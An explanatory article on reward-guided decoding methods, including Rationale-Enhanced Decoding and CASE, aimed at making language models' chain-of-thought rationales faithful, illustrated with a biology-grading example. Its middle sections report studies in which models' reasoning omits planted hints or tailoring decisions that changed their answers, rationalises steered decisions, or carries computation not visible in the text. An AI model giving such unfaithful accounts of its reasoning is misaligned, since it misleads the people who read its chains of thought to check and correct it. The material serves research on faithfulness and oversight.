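# Reward-guided decoding for faithful chain-of-thought rationales in language models

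## Rationales, faithfulness and decoding

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model without changing the model itself. A program scores candidate texts during generation and favours those that score well. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists fewer invented facts and safer output among the uses of such control. A more recent use concerns the explanations models give for their answers, which should reflect what the answers depended on but often do not.

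### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input *x* (say, an exam question and a student's answer) and the tokens written so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes a new distribution for the next position. This continues until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text *y* with *T* tokens is the product of the individual steps:

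$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t* and $y_{<t}$ denotes all tokens before it. Each token therefore affects every later one, and ordinary generation does not go back to revise earlier tokens.

Decoding turns these distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Temperature sampling draws each token at random after dividing the logits by a number (the temperature), which sharpens the distribution when it is below one and flattens it when it is above one. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, extends all of them at each step, and returns the most probable complete text it has found. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out that temperature affects only how widely decoding explores the model's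 distribution, not the model's knowledge.

The choice of decoding procedure can change the text a model produces. Suppose a model that grades biology answers has written "The student describes", and treat each word as one token. The next word is "some" with probability 0.6 or "exocytosis" with probability 0.4. The likeliest word after "some" has probability 0.3, and the likeliest after "exocytosis" has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes "some" and gets a continuation with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Beam search that keeps two partial texts retains both openings and finds the continuation with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Even a perfect search of this kind would find only the text the model assigns the highest probability, and that probability does not measure whether the text gives a true account of the grade.

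### Rationales, and three ways to judge them

A rationale is the text, before or after an answer, in which a model explains the answer or works it out. A chain of thought is a rationale written step by step, usually before the answer. Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that this early work was mainly about performance, and that writing out intermediate steps made models much better at complex problems. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought routinely, and people increasingly read the chains to check how a model reached its answer.

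An example from school biology helps separate the different things one might want from a rationale. *Drift* (Li, Yan and He, 2025), which presents a decoding method for rationales, uses a student's answer about two ways substances cross a cell's membrane. In endocytosis, the membrane wraps around something outside the cell and brings it in. In exocytosis, a wrapped substance inside the cell moves out, and in the student's words "part of the membrane disolves" to release it. The model has to output a grade followed by a rationale. We assume that the marking scheme gives one point for each process correctly described, so this answer deserves two.

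The grade is correct if it matches the marking scheme. The rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, such as a biology teacher, and faithful if it reflects what the grade depended on. Each of the invented outputs in the following table has exactly one of these properties.

| Model's output | What the grade depended on | Correct grade | Plausible rationale | Faithful rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
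| 2 points; the student explains how mitochondria release energy | The length of the answer | Yes | No | No |
| 1 point; endocytosis is clear, but the account of exocytosis leaves out how the substance reaches the cell's surface | The misspelling "disolves" | No | Yes | No |
| 1 point; "dissolves" is misspelled | The misspelling "disolves" | No | No | Yes |

The last two outputs have the same grade and the same cause. A teacher would probably find the longer rationale more acceptable but would learn nothing from it about the fault in the grader. The rationale about spelling looks foolish, but it shows exactly what to fix. One could confirm the cause by correcting the spelling and rerunning the model to see whether the grade rises to two. An input changed in one respect like this is called a counterfactual input.

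Li and colleagues removed one key element from the real answer and compared how two models graded the two versions. The base model, a Llama-3 model without extra training, gave the full answer 0 points, although its rationale noted that the student had identified two specific processes. It gave the shortened answer 1 point, with a rationale that vaguely cited missing detail, so the grade rose although the answer had got worse. The expert model, the same Llama model after training on biology exams, lowered its grade from 2 points to 1. Its rationale had credited both processes for the full answer but credited only exocytosis for the shortened one. The grade and rationale changed together, as they should if both depended on the missing passage. However, this is one example, chosen to illustrate a contrast, and a model could in principle change its grade for one reason and its rationale for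 another.

### What counts as faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They warn against conflating the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

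Two practical rules follow from their argument, and both are easy to break. People cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing a rationale with a reference answer from the marking scheme does not measure faithfulness either, because a faithful rationale for a wrong grade reflects what caused that grade and will therefore look wrong.

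What faithfulness is, stated exactly, remains unsettled. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature, only tests that rested on unstated assumptions, of which they identified three:

- Two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model gives similar outputs for similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

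All of these assumptions can fail in the grading example. Two graders may agree on every script while one attends to biology and the other to length. The independence assumption fails if the marking scheme awards a point only when both processes appear, since neither passage then has value by itself. Five years later, Li and colleagues still report that no universally accepted or formal definition of faithfulness exists. They use a narrower criterion, whether the rationale addresses the key information in the input. This is easier to test, but a rationale can mention every key element of a student's answer and still misreport what determined the grade.

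Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information and will deviate from the real reasoning on some inputs. A researcher who looks hard enough will find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs.

### Evidence that rationales leave things out

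Turpin et al. (2023) showed in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that a chain of thought can easily omit the cause of an answer. They planted cues in prompts that pushed models towards particular options. In one version, they reordered the choices in the worked examples so that the correct one was always (A). Cues towards wrong answers cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. The chains of thought justified the favoured option without mentioning the cue, sometimes with plausible reasons that exploited an ambiguity in the question. Without worked examples in the prompt, asking for a chain of thought could even make a model more susceptible to the cue than asking for the answer alone.

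Turpin offers several reasons why models give unfaithful explanations. The most important is that the usual training objectives don't reward a model for accurately reporting why it produced an output. Models also learn from explanations written by people, who leave out causes and often write to persuade. Developers who train a model on human ratings may also be rewarding explanations that merely look good to the raters.

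Newer reasoning models do better on some cues and badly on others. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints towards a wrong option. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen that option in an earlier conversation. A different automatic classifier put the overall rate for the same cases at 82.6%, so these figures depend a good deal on how acknowledgement is measured.

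The position of the cue also affects faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. They counted how often a chain of thought recorded the decision to tailor the answer, a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference. All 15 models omitted the decision more often when the cue came through a software tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference was 8 percentage points in one model and 77 in another.

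*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so silence about a cue would not prove that a rationale is unfaithful. This argument has some force, since every explanation omits something. It is weaker where the omitted item changed the answer, as in Young's cases, because that is the item a reader would most want to know about. Passing a planted-cue test does not prove faithfulness either. Turpin describes the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a model that passes may still leave out a cause that nobody thought to plant.

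### Why intervene at decoding

One response to these findings is to train the model differently, but for models with tens of billions of parameters this takes substantial computing resources and has to be repeated for each new model. Rewording the prompt takes little computing, but small changes in wording can greatly affect performance. Wang and colleagues give three reasons to intervene during text generation instead: it doesn't require retraining or altering the underlying model, the same method usually works on other models of the same general type, and some of the techniques, including decoding methods, are easier to interpret.

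The reward that steers decoding is a number that rates how good a complete or partial text is for a given purpose. In the biology example, a reward might be high for a rationale that names the processes the student described, and low for one that would fit any answer. Because the reward is separate from the base model, a school could replace it with one for chemistry without changing the grader's weights. It could also adjust how much influence the reward has from one run to the next.

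Methods that adjust the choice of each token need the model's logits or probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide, although methods that compare finished texts can work without them. Scoring candidates also takes computing time whenever the model is used, while most of the computation for retraining happens at the start.

Choosing the reward is the harder problem. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) treats a reward as a proxy for what the user would find acceptable, which usually can't be measured directly. The gap between proxy and goal is especially wide for faithfulness. A reward based on how good a rationale sounds would favour the second output in the table, the convincing one about exocytosis, over the honest one about spelling. And if the model writes the grade before the rationale, choosing better words for the rationale cannot change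 what the grade depended on.

The designer first decides what the rationale must reflect and how to express that goal as a probability distribution over texts. The designer then chooses rewards that serve as proxies for the goal, and a sampling or search algorithm that finds high-scoring texts with an acceptable amount of computation. Tests on changed inputs then establish whether the rationales have become more faithful or only more persuasive. Finally, the designer judges whether the improvement justifies any loss of accuracy and the added computing time.

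## Making the answer depend on the rationale

Before choosing a reward, a designer has to decide whether the model writes its answer or its rationale first. This decision limits what any reward on the rationale can achieve. Let *x* be the input, *r* the rationale and *a* the answer. If the rationale comes first, the model generates the pair with probability

$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r)$$

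If the answer comes first, the probability is

$$p(a, r \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, a)$$

The usual names for these designs, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), are explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain.

The order in which the program draws the tokens shows whether the rationale caused the answer or the answer caused the rationale. The algebra alone does not, because any joint distribution over the two can be factored either way. Changing the order can also change the distribution itself. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that order alone could significantly change the answers of two image-and-text models. Fine-tuning on explanations made the answers more consistent but left some sensitivity to order.

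### An answer-first rationale can only report

If the biology grader writes "1 point" before its rationale, the written rationale cannot have caused the grade. The rationale may still describe the cause accurately, because the model's internal processing of the student's answer can shape both the grade and the rationale.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text accurately describes how the model decided. Only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful, but a rationale written before or after the answer can be explanatorily faithful.

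*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical criterion for an explanation's accuracy, which is whether it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The grader's invented remark about spelling meets this criterion, but its more convincing invented rationale about exocytosis does not.

Generating the answer before the rationale does not make the rationale likely to be an accurate report of how the model reached that answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation produced after the label has no structural guarantee of faithfulness. Drift generates the answer first, so its rewards have to make the rationale a more accurate report.

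### A rationale-first answer can bypass the text

A rationale $r$ written before the answer $a$ can influence it, but $p(a \mid x, r)$ is also conditioned on the input $x$, so the model can take the answer directly from $x$ and give the rationale little or no weight. In the extreme case, $p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x)$ for every rationale, and the rationale has no effect on the answer.

A Llama model trained with a method called FoCus was asked what students can determine just by looking at two fossils from different rock layers. It wrote that the layers give the fossils' relative age, "not the exact age", and then chose the option "the exact age of the fossils", contradicting its stated reasoning.

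Some evidence suggests that models settle on a decision before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on models' internal activations to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases it could predict this before the first reasoning token. Shifting the activations flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often rationalised the new decision in their chain of thought. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) similarly describes models that keep writing after a probe can detect strong confidence in one answer, without disclosing that confidence.

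*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows, however, that a probe placed just before a model names a candidate answer may be detecting the upcoming mention and not a final decision. Even a strong reading of the final answer does not show when the model committed to it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because choosing whether to call a tool may need no written working, while multi-step arithmetic often does.

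### What decoding can and cannot change

Decoding chooses the text that later tokens are conditioned on, but it does not change the weights, which determine the probabilities the model assigns in a given context. A better rationale therefore improves the answer only if it changes the model's answer probabilities.

Suppose the grader awards 2 points with probability 0.70 after a rationale that credits both processes, and with probability 0.68 after one that credits only exocytosis. Replacing one rationale with the other would barely change the probability of 2 points. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.10, the rationale would largely determine the grade. A reward can favour one rationale over the other, but it cannot make the grade depend more on which rationale is used.

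An answer-first grader might write four complete texts, three with a grade of 1 and one with a grade of 2. If the text with the grade of 2 has the highest-scoring rationale, the program returns 2 points. Choosing by reward has then changed the student's grade, although the rationale did not cause the grade in any of the four texts. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that selecting among candidates does not change the mechanism that generates the answer.

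A designer can make the answer follow the rationale by changing either how the program combines the model's predictions or how the model computes them.

### Rationale-Enhanced Decoding

Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, combine predictions in this way for models that answer questions about images. They first tested whether such models use their own rationales. On GQA, a set of questions about images, Gemma-3-12B answered 41.76% correctly with its own rationale and 41.75% with a rationale written for a different image and question. Without the image, the same swap cut accuracy from 37.87% to 16.21%. The model could use a rationale, but made little use of its content when the image was available.

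Rationale-Enhanced Decoding (RED) therefore never asks the model to answer from the image and the rationale together. At each step of the answer it runs the model on two contexts. One contains the image *x* and the question *q*, the other the rationale *r* and the question. For the next answer token *a*, write

$$u(a) = p(a \mid x, q), \qquad v(a) = p(a \mid r, q)$$

Both also depend on the answer tokens already written, which the notation leaves out. The method looks for a new distribution π that favours tokens the rationale makes likely, while paying a penalty for moving away from the image-based distribution. It maximises

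$$\sum_a \pi(a)\log v(a) \;-\; \beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{u(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward, where the reward for a token is its log-probability given the rationale. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from *u*. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and β > 0 sets the price of departure. With λ = 1/β, the two sums combine into

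$$-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{u(a)\,v(a)^{\lambda}}$$

Let *Z* be the sum of $u(a)\,v(a)^{\lambda}$ over all tokens, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,u(a)\,v(a)^{\lambda}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. Since *Z* does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π = π\*, π\* is the unique optimum. In practice, the program adds λ times the log-probabilities from the rationale to those from the image and renormalises. The result is optimal for each token separately, but not in general for an answer of several tokens.

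Suppose the question is what colour a cup is. The image favours red and the rationale favours blue:

| Answer | From the image, *u* | From the rationale, *v* | RED, λ = 0.5 | RED, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Green | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

For λ = 1, the products for red, blue and green are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.34, gives the last column. Greedy decoding answers "red" at λ = 0.5 and "blue" at λ = 1, switching at about λ = 0.55. Multiplication also keeps a token unlikely if either source gives it a probability near zero, which a weighted average would not do. On GQA with Gemma-3-12B, the product reached 47.50% accuracy and a weighted average reached 44.67%.

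Yamaguchi and colleagues then swapped the rationales again, this time using structured descriptions of the objects in each image. The table gives accuracy on GQA in per cent:

| Model and decoding | Own rationale | Rationale from GPT-4 | Rationale for another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary | 44.50 | 45.61 | 44.30 |
| Gemma-3-12B, RED | 47.50 | 50.04 | 43.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary | 46.69 | 50.85 | 51.76 |
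| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RED | 61.92 | 63.11 | 41.74 |

With ordinary decoding, Qwen did better with irrelevant rationales than with its own. Under RED, irrelevant rationales lowered its score by 20 points, and GPT-4's rationales helped both models. This is good evidence that RED makes the answer depend on the rationale's content.

The size of RED's accuracy gain depends on the baseline. Qwen scored 60.88% on GQA without any rationale, so RED mostly recovered the accuracy lost to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The gain was larger on the mathematical benchmark MathVista, where accuracy was 70.60% with RED and text rationales, compared with 64.70% with no rationale. Averaged over the benchmarks, RED took about two-thirds longer per question than answering directly, but slightly less time than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. It also needs somewhat more memory to run the two contexts in parallel.

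In RED, the rationale influences the answer but is not the only influence. If the image-based distribution favours red because most cups in the training data were red, that bias stays in the product, and the rationale may not mention it. The researchers also chose λ for accuracy on validation questions, and that value may not be the one that makes the answer depend most on the rationale.

The published tests of RED cover only image-and-text models. To use it for the biology grader, a designer would have to decide what replaces the question in both contexts. The marking scheme is an obvious candidate, with the student's answer replacing the image.

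### CASE

CASE, short for Causal Alignment and Structural Enforcement, aims for a stricter condition: the input should affect the answer only through the rationale. In symbols, the model should generate

$$p(r, a \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid r)$$

The term $p(a \mid r)$ no longer contains the input *x*. Wang, Yao and colleagues consider it risky to train a model directly on this form, because many rationales are valid for one answer and the model may learn to write rationales that simply reveal the answer. They instead start from an ordinary rationale-first model, train it to follow rationales, and prevent the input from directly influencing the answer when the model is used.

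The training data consist of ordinary examples and three altered versions of them. For the biology grader they would look like this:

- **Original:** the student's answer, a rationale crediting both processes, and a grade of 2.
- **Changed rationale:** the same student's answer, a rationale arguing that exocytosis is missing, and a grade of 1.
- **Misleading input:** the student's answer with an added line saying that a professor believes the grade is 0, the original rationale, and a grade of 2.
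- **Empty input:** no student's answer, the original rationale, and a grade of 2.

The model learns to produce both the rationale and the grade on the original examples, but only the grade on the altered ones. This teaches it to follow a given rationale without teaching it to write false ones.

The second part of CASE works during generation. Language models of this kind are transformers, in which each token position gathers information from earlier positions through attention, a weighted average whose weights come from computed scores. CASE sets the score between each answer position and each masked input position to minus infinity in every layer, which makes the weight zero. The answer positions can then draw on the rationale but not directly on the masked input. The mask changes the model's computation but not its parameters, so it goes further than ordinary decoding and requires access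 to the model's internals.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks, with 500 test questions from each. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions:

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes when dots replace the rationale | Answer changes when the question changes but the rationale stays |
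|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 2.8% |
| Training and mask | 86.8% | 62.4% | 0.8% |

If the answer depends only on the rationale, the third column should be high and the last one low. The mask accounts for most of the improvement. Some of that improvement is almost guaranteed by the design, because an answer that cannot draw directly on the question has little information left to use once dots replace the rationale. The researchers combined the measures in those two columns with an early-answering test, which cuts the rationale short, and a test that replaces the rationale with one for a different answer. CASE had the best combined score in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark, on average 37% above the strongest alternative.

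Across the 12 pairings, the full method averaged 74.9% accuracy, the same as training without the mask, though individual results ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 4.8. Training matters because masking an untrained model could lower accuracy substantially. For example, masking reduced the accuracy of an untrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge from 72.8% to 66.6%.

### What the mask leaves open

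On multiple-choice tasks, the mask leaves the answer options visible because the model needs them to turn its reasoning into a letter. On StrategyQA, which asks true-or-false questions, CASE masks only 80% of the question's tokens so that the model still has some information about what it is judging. Masking the whole question lowered Llama's accuracy there from 76.6% to 71.4%.

The answer can also draw on the model's internal states from the rationale. The model computes a state at each position in the rationale while it can still attend to the question, and these states can carry information that the words do not express. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as passing through the chain of thought, although someone who reads only the text cannot see it.

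The StrategyQA results suggest that this route matters. With the whole question masked, replacing the question while keeping the rationale's words changed Llama's answer in 65% of cases. Two random draws from the same true-or-false distribution would disagree at most half the time, so the replacement question must have had some effect. Because direct attention was blocked, that effect probably came through the internal states. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) provides related evidence that text can support computation its words do not show. Adding meaningless filler tokens can improve a model's results on tasks such as four-digit multiplication.

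Deleting the question and computing the answer afresh from the rationale's text would close this route. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer in this way and compared them with similarly trained models that could still see the question. Accuracy without the question was 55.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.7% with it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 57.1% without the question and 63.3% with it. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was slightly higher without the question, at 79.9% compared with 78.6%. The effect of removing the question therefore varies considerably with the task.

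### Dependence without justification

Even a text-only link does not ensure that the reasoning supports the answer. A grader could write "The student explains how mitochondria release energy. The grade is 2 points" and then copy the 2, so the grade would depend only on the last sentence of the rationale.

Garcia gave models ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems and varied the reasoning and the final answer line separately. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the correct answer in 95% of cases when the steps were wrong but the answer line was right, and in 40% when the steps were right but the answer line was wrong. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, at 98.7% and 35.3%. The effect nearly disappeared in Qwen 2.5-32B, which followed a wrong answer line in about 1% of cases.

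When Garcia corrupted the last third of the solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. After he removed the sentence stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. A test of dependence should therefore remove the explicit answer from the rationale. These models were reading solutions rather than writing them, so the steps may still play a part during generation.

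When the answer depends more on the rationale, more of the rationale's mistakes carry over into the answer. In the example of the cup, setting λ = 1 changes "red" to "blue" whether or not the rationale is right. On ARC-Challenge, a rationale arguing for a different answer changed the CASE-trained Llama model's choice in 98.4% of cases. That counts as success in a test of faithfulness, but it leaves the model with almost no protection against a bad rationale. If a reward favours the convincing but false claim that the student's account of exocytosis is incomplete, and the grade follows the rationale, the student loses a point.

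## Stating the goal as a probability distribution and looking ahead

A reward scores each rationale but does not determine how often a program should return it, or how far the program's output should depart from what the base model would normally write. A designer specifies both by defining the probability distribution from which the program should sample.

### The target distribution

Let *x* be the input and *y* a complete text. A potential φ(*y*) is a non-negative number attached to each text, and it may also depend on *x*. The target distribution multiplies the base model's probability by the potential and divides by a normalising constant:

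$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\varphi(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\varphi(y)$$

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) write a wide range of steering tasks in this form. Only the ratios between potentials matter, because a factor common to all texts cancels against *Z*. A potential of zero rules a text out. Steering only redistributes probability among texts the base model could already write, because no potential can raise a probability of zero.

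Suppose the biology grader has a 0.8 probability of opening its rationale with a generic phrase ("The student shows some understanding") and a 0.2 probability of opening with a specific one ("The student describes exocytosis"). The generic opening leads to a faithful rationale 10% of the time and the specific opening 90% of the time. Suppose also that a scorer gives faithful rationales a potential of 1 and all others 0.1.

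| Opening | Rationale | Base probability | Potential | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | Faithful | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| Generic | Unfaithful | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.216 |
| Specific | Faithful | 0.18 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.539 |
| Specific | Unfaithful | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The products add up to *Z* = 0.334, and dividing each product by *Z* gives the last column. The probability of a faithful rationale is 26% under the base model and 0.26 / 0.334, or about 78%, under the target distribution.

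### Prior times likelihood

The target has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and renormalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

When all potentials lie between 0 and 1, each can be read as the probability that a rationale passes a check. For example, a checker might pass every faithful rationale and one in ten of the others. The target is then the distribution of the rationales that pass, and *Z* is the share that pass, here about a third. A program could sample from the target exactly by writing whole rationales, keeping each with probability equal to its potential, and discarding the rest. It would write about three rationales for every one it kept. The number of attempts needed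 grows quickly as passes become rarer. Zhao and colleagues note that this procedure can need hundreds of thousands of attempts in one of their tests, which asked a small model for stories that a classifier would almost certainly call toxic.

The "prior" here is only how often the base model writes a text, so a fluent falsehood can have a high one.

### From a reward to a potential

Rewards can be negative, and potentials cannot. The usual conversion is

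$$\varphi(y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r* is the reward and β is a positive number. Other conversions would also give valid potentials, but this one solves a natural optimisation problem. Suppose we want a distribution π with a high expected reward, and charge it β for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

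Since *r*(*y*) = β log φ(*y*), the rearrangement from Rationale-Enhanced Decoding works for whole texts too, and gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The target distribution is therefore the unique optimum. Decoding aims for this optimum by sampling, while reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, a common method of fine-tuning language models, aims for it by changing the model's weights.

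Korbak and colleagues point out that, without the penalty, maximising expected reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text or texts, even if the reward is perfect.

To see the effect of β in the grading example, let a faithful rationale earn a reward of 0 and an unfaithful one −1. A potential of 0.1 for unfaithful rationales then corresponds to β = 1/ln 10, or about 0.43. Other values give different targets:

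| β | Potential if unfaithful | Specific opening under the target | Faithful rationale under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Near 1 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 35% | 49% |
| 0.43 | 0.10 | 54% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 68% | 98% |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 69% | Near 100% |

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Readers comparing papers should also check the convention, because Zhao and colleagues write exp(β*r*), so that a larger β means stronger steering. Theory gives little help in choosing the value. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited guidance on such settings, so designers usually have to tune β on examples.

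The target is a distribution, and its most probable text may represent it poorly. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show this for a model completing "The Fed says". A search for the most probable completion under a limit on word length returned just "no". The model gave that completion a low probability, but it spread the probability of longer completions over a huge number of wordings, so no single one was as probable. A search for the best-scoring rationale could favour a short, empty verdict for the same reason.

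### One potential per step

Some rewards apply to a text while it is still incomplete. The Feynman–Kac form, which comes from the mathematics of random processes, gives each step its own potential:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\psi_t(y_{1:t})$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the text up to and including token *t*, and $\psi_t$ is the potential applied at that token. The potential of the whole text is the product of the step potentials. Lew and colleagues adapted this form to language models, and Li and colleagues use it to state Drift's goal. However, Drift's algorithm returns the candidate with the highest average score rather than a sample from the target distribution.

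A reward for the complete text fits the same form if every earlier potential equals 1. The designer can also spread it over the steps, provided the product stays the same. *SteerX* (2025), which steers the generation of three-dimensional scenes, states this condition explicitly. One way to meet it is to give each partial text a provisional reward $\hat r_t$, starting from $\hat r_0 = 0$ and ending at the true reward $\hat r_T = r(y)$, and to set

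$$\psi_t = \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_t - \hat r_{t-1}}{\beta}\right)$$

Multiplying the potentials cancels the provisional rewards and leaves exp(*r*/β). A bad provisional reward therefore doesn't change the final target, though it can direct computation towards the wrong partial texts. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses provisional rewards in this way for image generators, and the samples approach the intended target as the number of candidates grows.

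### Why the right next token is hard to find

The formula for the target distribution scores whole texts, but a language model produces one token at a time. So the probability of the next token under the target depends on everything that could follow it.

Lew and colleagues show what goes wrong if a program ignores this. They asked for completions of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters, and blocked any token that would immediately break the rule. The program wrote "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck. The fragment "mortg" has five letters, so the rule allowed it, but every natural continuation would break the rule.

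An exact calculation would have to cover every continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens left to write, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> of them.

The quantity that summarises all these continuations is the lookahead value, the expected product of the potentials still to come if the base model finishes the text:

$$L_t(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\psi_s(y_{1:s})\right]$$

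A complete text has nothing still to come, so $L_T = 1$. Earlier values follow by working backwards, one token at a time:

$$L_{t-1}(y_{<t}) = \sum_v p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\psi_t(y_{<t}, v)\,L_t(y_{<t}, v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary. At the very start, the lookahead value $L_0$ equals the normalising constant *Z*. The exact rule for choosing the next token is then

$$\pi^*(v \mid y_{<t}, x) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\psi_t(y_{<t}, v)\,L_t(y_{<t}, v)}{L_{t-1}(y_{<t})}$$

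A program with every lookahead value could sample from the target perfectly, one token at a time, without discarding anything. Zhao and colleagues derived the recursion and this rule for the case where only the complete text has a potential. They call their approximation of the lookahead value a twist function. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of essentially the same quantity. In reinforcement learning, this logarithm is called the soft value function.

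Rationale-Enhanced Decoding applies this rule without the lookahead value, which is why it is optimal only token by token.

### The two openings, worked through

Treat the opening as one step and the rest of the rationale as a second, with the potential falling due at the end. The lookahead values of the openings are

$$L_1(\text{generic}) = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

$$L_1(\text{specific}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.91$$

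Multiplying by the base probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152 and 0.2 × 0.91 = 0.182. These sum to 0.334, which matches *Z*. The program should therefore choose the specific opening with probability 0.182 / 0.334, or 54%, although the base model chooses it only 20% of the time.

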